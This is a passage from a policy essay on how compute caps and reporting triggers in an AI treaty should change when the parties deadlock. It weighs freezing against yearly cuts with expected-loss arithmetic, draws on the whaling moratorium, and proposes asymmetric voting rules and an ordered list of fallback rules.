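| Lowered twofold a year | 3.1 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^24 | $8,400 |
| Lowered threefold a year | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^24 | $1,100 |
| Expired | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Over five years, freezing the threshold keeps the FLOP number the same but loosens the cap 243-fold when measured by capability. Halving the number each year lowers it by 97%, but the largest lawful run still has almost eight times the effective compute it had at the start. Cutting the number to a third each year holds capability steady, but by the end it forbids runs that cost about as much as a laptop, so a ban that at first restricted developers with a million dollars to spend would also restrict students.

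For a cap, capability is a better baseline than FLOP or the number of developers, since the ban is meant to keep certain systems from existing. But holding capability steady may be stricter than necessary. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall. The danger from a given capability also depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. If governments used the five years to fix vulnerable software and improve disease surveillance, a cap that fell only twofold a year might hold the risk steady. Even the threefold cut could leave the world less safe if the number of malicious users multiplied in the meantime.

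### The case for tightening

MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a catastrophically dangerous system. Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, help little. They predict how well a model will guess the next piece of a text, but forecasters must still work out what that score implies about abilities that matter in the world. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard.

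Tightening a compute threshold late could be useless. Scher and colleagues argue that limits have to take effect before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of the model as well as the training of new ones. If a rule tightens the threshold only after there is proof of danger, that proof may come from a dangerous model that a developer has already trained.

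In a 1974 article on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general version of this argument. They showed that when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own. Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley and is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. Building now brings an average gain of 1. If the owners will know next year which outcome to expect, they can wait and build only in the good case, for an average gain of 5, minus any loss from the year's delay. Waiting can be better even if the owners are not averse to risk.

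Raising a cap, or letting it loosen through drift, is like building a dam. It is hard to undo, because nobody can reliably recall a model that others have copied. Keeping a strict cap is like waiting to build. The comparison holds only if the parties learn something useful while they wait and can act on it afterwards.

The parties might learn a good deal while they wait. MIRI suggests that if a halt really stopped progress in algorithms and data, scaling laws might start to give solid predictions, because the conditions they depend on would hold. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people understand models better. But some knowledge comes only from training larger models, which a strict cap rules out. If the parties mostly need that kind of knowledge, waiting is worth much less.

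The case for tightening by default is weaker when it comes to acting on new knowledge. A driver who brakes in fog can release the brake alone once it clears, but under consensus either party could keep the threshold tight even after the uncertainty that justified tightening had been resolved.

MIRI's default rule does not follow from its own reasoning, because leaving the threshold unchanged loosens the cap unless the research restrictions hold. If they do not fully hold, the case for caution would support an automatic cut to the threshold.

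### The case for holding or loosening

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, starts from the same uncertainty as MIRI but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that no policy with a compute threshold has justified its number, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, although Aya has only 4.5% as many parameters. Regulators have to examine too many models if they set the number too low, and the threshold becomes "decorative" if they set it too high. She would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts each year to cover the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures.

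The two positions conflict less than they seem. Hooker discusses the reporting thresholds in American and European rules, where a badly set threshold wastes the time of scarce technical staff. MIRI discusses a ban, and believes a badly set threshold could lead to human extinction. Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a poor guide to capability, which is a problem for a cap too, but it does not show whether a cap should err toward being too strict or too loose.

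Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as a dilemma for regulators. If a given capability needs less compute, a threshold has to fall to keep covering it. But a lower threshold also covers startups and academics, which increases their burden and the cost of supervising them. A regulator can raise the threshold to relieve small developers, but only by accepting a higher risk.

A strict cap also causes losses that nobody can observe directly, because developers never build the systems it rules out. MIRI concedes that too low a threshold would forgo a huge amount of value. Better medical or scientific models might save lives during a deadlock, and the deaths they would have prevented are irreversible too. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible losses therefore counts against a strict cap as well as a loose one, though the loss from a loose cap could be far greater if MIRI is right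 about extinction.

Other critics doubt that bans are the right tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions on who can build advanced AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They want governments to invest in resilience to misuse from any source. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain far cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, AI systems may be able to attack vital infrastructure before anyone has secured it.

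MIRI's low starting point is another argument for keeping the threshold unchanged, at least for a while. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. If methods improve threefold a year from a 2025 base, it would take 5.7 years for a run under a frozen cap to match Grok 4's effective compute. MIRI judged in late 2025 that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it. On those assumptions, a five-year freeze would do little harm. If methods improve tenfold a year, though, the margin lasts only 2.7 years, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP, like the one in *A Narrow Path*, has no such margin because it already exceeds the compute used for Grok 4.

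### An expected-loss comparison

Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Take a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and a deadlock of five years. The default either freezes the number or cuts it threefold a year, and each choice can go wrong:

expected loss with a frozen number = p × D

expected loss with yearly cuts = B + c × h × D

D is the loss from a catastrophe, and p is the chance that drift under the frozen cap leads to one that the cuts would have prevented. B is the benefit the world gives up because of the cuts. The strict default also adds a chance c that the treaty breaks because a government leaves or trains in secret, and h is the chance that a catastrophe then follows.

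The starting values are B = 1, D = 100, p = 5%, c = 20% and h = 10%. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Loss with a frozen number | Loss with yearly cuts | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Yearly cuts |
| Danger probably starts above what the frozen cap allows, so p = 2% | 2 | 3 | Frozen number |
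| A catastrophe costs 20 instead of 100 | 1 | 1.4 | Frozen number |
| The cuts add a 60% chance of breaking the treaty | 5 | 7 | Frozen number |
| Nobody can relax the strict cap for 20 years | 5 | 5.9 | Frozen number |

The last row assumes that after five years the parties learn whether the extra capability would have been safe. There is a 95% chance it would have been, and if so, each further five years under the strict cap wastes another 1.

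A larger D favors the cuts only if p is larger than c × h. If the catastrophe is a hundred times worse, at D = 10,000, the starting values give a loss of 500 for the frozen number and 201 for the cuts. With the same D but a 60% chance of breaking the treaty, the losses are 500 and 601. Increasing D further would not change which default is better, because the stricter one now carries the higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who considers AI extremely dangerous could therefore still prefer the looser default if they think a government would walk away from the stricter one.

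The formula slightly overstates the loss from the cuts, because developers would recover some of the benefits counted in B if the treaty collapsed. It also adds both parties' losses together, although a government with leading AI companies would bear much more of B than its neighbours.

### Why a trigger needs a different default

None of this applies directly to a trigger, because a run above it remains lawful. If the trigger is too low, a developer files an unnecessary report or waits for an inspector, and if it is too high, a risky run goes ahead without being reported or inspected.

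If the trigger is lowered at the same rate as training efficiency improves, within a few years it would cover runs that a single H100 can finish in a day or two, and inspectors cannot approve every such run. If they have time for 100 thorough inspections a year, they can examine every run when the trigger covers 100. If it covers 1,000 and they choose at random, they will miss a given dangerous run nine times out of ten. Lowering a trigger can therefore make it less protective, which is not true of a cap that inspectors can enforce.

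A frozen trigger has the opposite weakness, since after a little over four years a developer could match the cap's original capability without reporting anything. Drafters could address both problems with two triggers. The threshold for a simple automatic declaration would fall on a schedule. The threshold for inspection and approval would depend on how many runs inspectors can handle, with a ceiling so that the largest runs always need approval.

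Errors at a trigger are also easier to correct case by case than errors at a cap. Heim and Koessler note that under the EU AI Act, a company whose model passes the compute threshold can drop the extra precautions if it shows that the model poses no systemic risk. They would let tests of the model determine which safeguards it finally needs. A treaty with a similar procedure could let its trigger err on the strict side during a deadlock, because developers of harmless models could get an exemption without a vote. An exemption from a cap is riskier, since the tests would come after the training that the cap exists to prevent.

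### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling is a long-running test of the claim that parties can always relax a strict limit later. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) puts catch limits in a schedule that the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority of members voting. A government that objects within the time limit is not bound by the amendment.

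In 1982 the commission set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. The text had no end date, but it required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and to consider other limits. Many whaling governments took the ban to be temporary, according to a former chair of the commission cited in The Week's *Did Japan ever really stop commercial whaling?*

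In 1994 the International Whaling Commission endorsed a formula for calculating safe catches, but did not use it because members wanted an inspection scheme first and never agreed on one. At the same meeting Japan asked for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal villages and lost by 14 votes to 9. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution declaring the ban on commercial whaling no longer necessary, but the ban stayed in place because lifting it required a three-quarters majority.

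Japan tried again in 2018. It proposed catch limits for abundant species and, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018), a campaign group's guide to that year's meeting, wanted a simple majority to be able to change quotas. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. The ban is now 40 years old. A resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting was dropped on 2 October 2026, the last day of the meeting in Hobart, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

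The commission had a strict default, a promised review and a scientific formula for replacing the ban, but it still could not relax the limit. It had no rule that would put the formula into effect if the review failed. It only had to "consider" other limits, so just over a quarter of the voters could keep the ban in place, or 23 if all 89 current members vote.

This should worry anyone who defends a tight compute cap on the grounds that it can be loosened later. In the expected-loss example, yearly cuts became the worse choice if nobody could relax them for 20 years, and the whaling ban has lasted twice that long. Conservationists would reply that the ban did what they wanted. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) says that commercial hunting killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century and that whale numbers have slowly risen since the ban. The ban shows that a strict default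 can last, but whether it has lasted too long depends on one's view of whaling.

### How whaling countries got out

Governments that wanted to hunt objected to the moratorium instead of waiting for a vote. They were Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, according to SeafoodSource's *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July*. Norway still hunts under its objection. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), members protested that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier resolutions calling on it to stop. Its quota is now 1,400 minke whales a year, though WAMC says whalers usually take far fewer.

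Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and then used a clause that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Iceland never objected. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and left the commission in 1992. It rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban and resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

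Japan gave notice in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. In *Whaling in Japan*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs blames the withdrawal on members that refused any step towards sustainable whaling, even though scientists had found some species abundant.

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission did less damage than it might seem. In the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the government promised to hunt only in its own waters, end its research hunts, and calculate its catch limits with the commission's formula. The research hunts had allowed about 640 whales a year in the Antarctic and the North Pacific, whereas Japan authorised up to 412 in 2026.

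A compute treaty could not count on such mild exits. According to WAMC, demand for whale meat in Japan fell from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000 now, so the ban's opponents had less to gain from leaving as time passed. Under a strict compute cap, the gains from leaving would grow as methods improved. Leaving could also do more harm, because one large training run outside the treaty could produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas killing a few hundred whales outside the rules leaves the rest of the population protected.

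### Secret training and sudden jumps

A default that tightens the threshold makes cheating more rewarding. After five years of threefold annual cuts, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would use 243 times as much compute as the largest lawful run. If the threshold were frozen, the same run would match the largest lawful runs, and a cheater would need a bigger cluster to gain a lead. Tightening would also make cheating easier, since sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed the lowered threshold in about three days. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building the technology themselves.

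Critics of tight caps also fear that methods might improve on paper for years while nobody may use them at scale. If the cap then collapsed, developers would apply all the improvements at once. Suppose the treaty ends after five years and a company repeats a run of Grok 4's size. With methods 243 times as efficient, that run would have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is 500 times the effective compute of the largest lawful run under a frozen cap, and about 120,000 times that of the largest under yearly cuts.

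However, the comparison with lawful runs exaggerates the difference between the two defaults. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, so the world would already be familiar with models of Grok 4's size. Measured from those models, the jump is 243-fold under both defaults. The size of the jump depends mainly on how much research continued. If restrictions had held improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the jump would be less than eightfold.

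The objection to tightening is stronger when the treaty's cap is near the frontier. If the cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and stays there, the best models improve gradually and governments can test each generation. If the cap instead falls to a third of its level each year, capabilities stand still, and if the treaty collapses after five years, the whole 243-fold efficiency gain takes effect at once.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their agreement leaves existing chips in use, a country that broke with it could move fast and leave others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but they judged the more permissive version a better trade-off. A default rule can do little about this danger, though inspectors who remain in the data centres during a deadlock would give other governments some warning.

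### Cutting more slowly than methods improve

Halving the cap each year is an obvious compromise between freezing it and cutting it to a third each year. Suppose the dangerous level of effective compute is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Halving then removes 63% of the risk that freezing would add, so p falls from 5% to about 1.8%. Suppose also that halving forgoes 63% of the benefits and is half as likely to break the treaty as cutting the cap to a third each year.

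| | Frozen number | Twofold cut | Threefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Twice the chance of breaking the treaty | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The compromise does better than both extremes only in the second row, because of the assumption that a somewhat gentler rule is much less likely to drive a party out. If the chance of collapse also fell by exactly 37%, the compromise would always rank between the two extremes. Drafters should therefore choose it because they believe governments tolerate moderate cuts and rebel against severe ones, not merely because it splits the difference.

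The cuts should be no faster than the rate of efficiency gains, since a faster schedule would shrink what developers may build even if nothing had become more dangerous. Estimates of that rate vary widely, so the maximum is uncertain. Cuts of about threefold a year, near the low end of the estimates, will probably let the cap loosen somewhat in effect. In a deadlock, a cap that is too loose is more tolerable than one that is too strict, because both parties may eventually want to correct a loose cap, while the party that favours a tight cap can block any correction of a strict one.

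### Easy tightening and hard loosening

Parties could also set different voting rules for lowering and raising the cap. If the treaty should err on the side of caution, lowering the cap should require fewer votes than raising it.

The whaling convention requires a three-quarters majority both to lift the ban on whaling, as whaling countries want, and to extend protection, as their opponents want. The result has been a standstill. At the Hobart meeting, supporters of a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Some likely supporters, including Finland and Luxembourg, were absent from the vote.

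Some other treaties make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a country may adjust its national target at any time with a view to making it more ambitious, but the text has no matching provision for weaker targets. Members of CITES, the endangered species convention, have agreed that a species on the strictest list must spend time on the second list, while they monitor the effects of trade, before they can delist it. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 also puts the burden of proof on those who want to loosen restrictions. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support.

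In a treaty with two dominant parties, the simplest asymmetric rule would let either party lower the cap but require both to raise it. With caps written as exponents, party A wants 23, party B wants 25, and the current cap is 24. A would immediately lower it to 23. In the earlier withdrawal example, B preferred no treaty to any cap more than 1.5 away from its ideal. A cap of 23 is 2 away, so B would leave, or would never have signed.

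Limiting how fast the cap can fall fixes this problem. Suppose one party can lower the cap only as fast as measured efficiency improves, which in the example is 1 every two years. After two years the cap is 23 and B's ideal has fallen to 24. B is still only 1 away from its ideal, so it has no reason to leave the treaty. A can stop efficiency gains from loosening the cap, but cannot use the rule to make the cap stricter in effect than it originally was.

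A vote among many parties needs another safeguard, because governments without AI companies can support a lower cap without giving anything up. In a treaty with 60 members, a cut might need 31 votes including that of the United States or China, while an increase might need 45 votes including both. Either power could then tighten the cap with broad support, but small states could not tighten it without the support of at least one of them.

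Dziuda and Loeper's model of lasting defaults suggests that making a cap hard to loosen can also make it harder to tighten. A government that doubts it will ever get a cut reversed may resist the cut even when it sees the danger. The remedy is to agree on how the cap will rise again before anyone lowers it. If the whaling commission's catch formula had automatically replaced the zero limit in 1994, opponents of whaling would have needed a vote to stop it. A compute treaty could provide that, after ten years, the cap triples each year if the technical body certifies agreed safety conditions, unless a majority objects. Such a rule is harder to write for compute than for whaling, because scientists can count whales and estimate a sustainable catch, but nobody yet has a formula for a safe amount of training compute.

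### An order of precedence

A treaty can contain several default rules if it states which one applies first. The end of LIBOR, the interest rate used in loans and bonds worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, showed why the order matters. Many older contracts were written with only a brief interruption in mind. They required the parties to ask a few banks for quotes and, if that failed, to keep using the last published rate. This would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its life, much as a frozen cap stays in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. Newer contracts listed replacement rates in a set order. For old American contracts without a workable replacement, Congress supplied one by law in 2022, before the main dollar rate ended in June 2023.

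No legislature stands above a treaty between great powers, so its drafters have to write the whole list themselves. The highest rule on the list that produces a number would apply:

1. An emergency order from the technical body, which can only lower the cap and ends automatically within a year.
2. The number that the parties last agreed on, until the next scheduled review.
3. An interim value from the technical body, within bounds that the treaty sets.
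4. A threefold yearly cut from the last number that was not an emergency order, down to a floor that inspectors can enforce.
5. The floor, for as long as the deadlock lasts.

Expiry is not on the list, so the treaty never leaves training without a limit. Parties may apply stricter domestic limits at any time. The table shows how the list might work with a floor of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Date | What happens | Rule in force | Cap (FLOP) |
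|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 0 | The parties agree on a cap | Agreed number | 10^24 |
| January, year 1 | Talks fail, and the technical body sets a value | Interim value | 4 × 10^23 |
| July, year 1 | Tests reveal a danger | Emergency order for six months | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| January, year 2 | The order ends, and blocked appointments have stopped the body from acting | Yearly cut | 1.3 × 10^23 |
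| January, year 3 | The next cut would go below the floor | Floor | 1.2 × 10^23 |

If methods improve threefold a year and the deadlock lasts until year five, effective compute at the floor reaches 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 29 times the original level. With a frozen threshold, it would be 243 times the original level. The list slows the drift for a few years, until the threshold reaches the lowest level that can be enforced.

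A party may also block one fallback to reach the next one on the list. If B expects the technical body to choose a value below the scheduled one, it gains by keeping the body without a quorum. A gains in the same way if it expects a value above the schedule. A default number alone can't remove both motives unless it is stricter than either party wants, which would again risk a party leaving or the treaty collapsing. The treaty could instead penalize obstruction in another way. For example, a party that blocked an appointment past the deadline could have its right to delay a new cap suspended until the body was working again.
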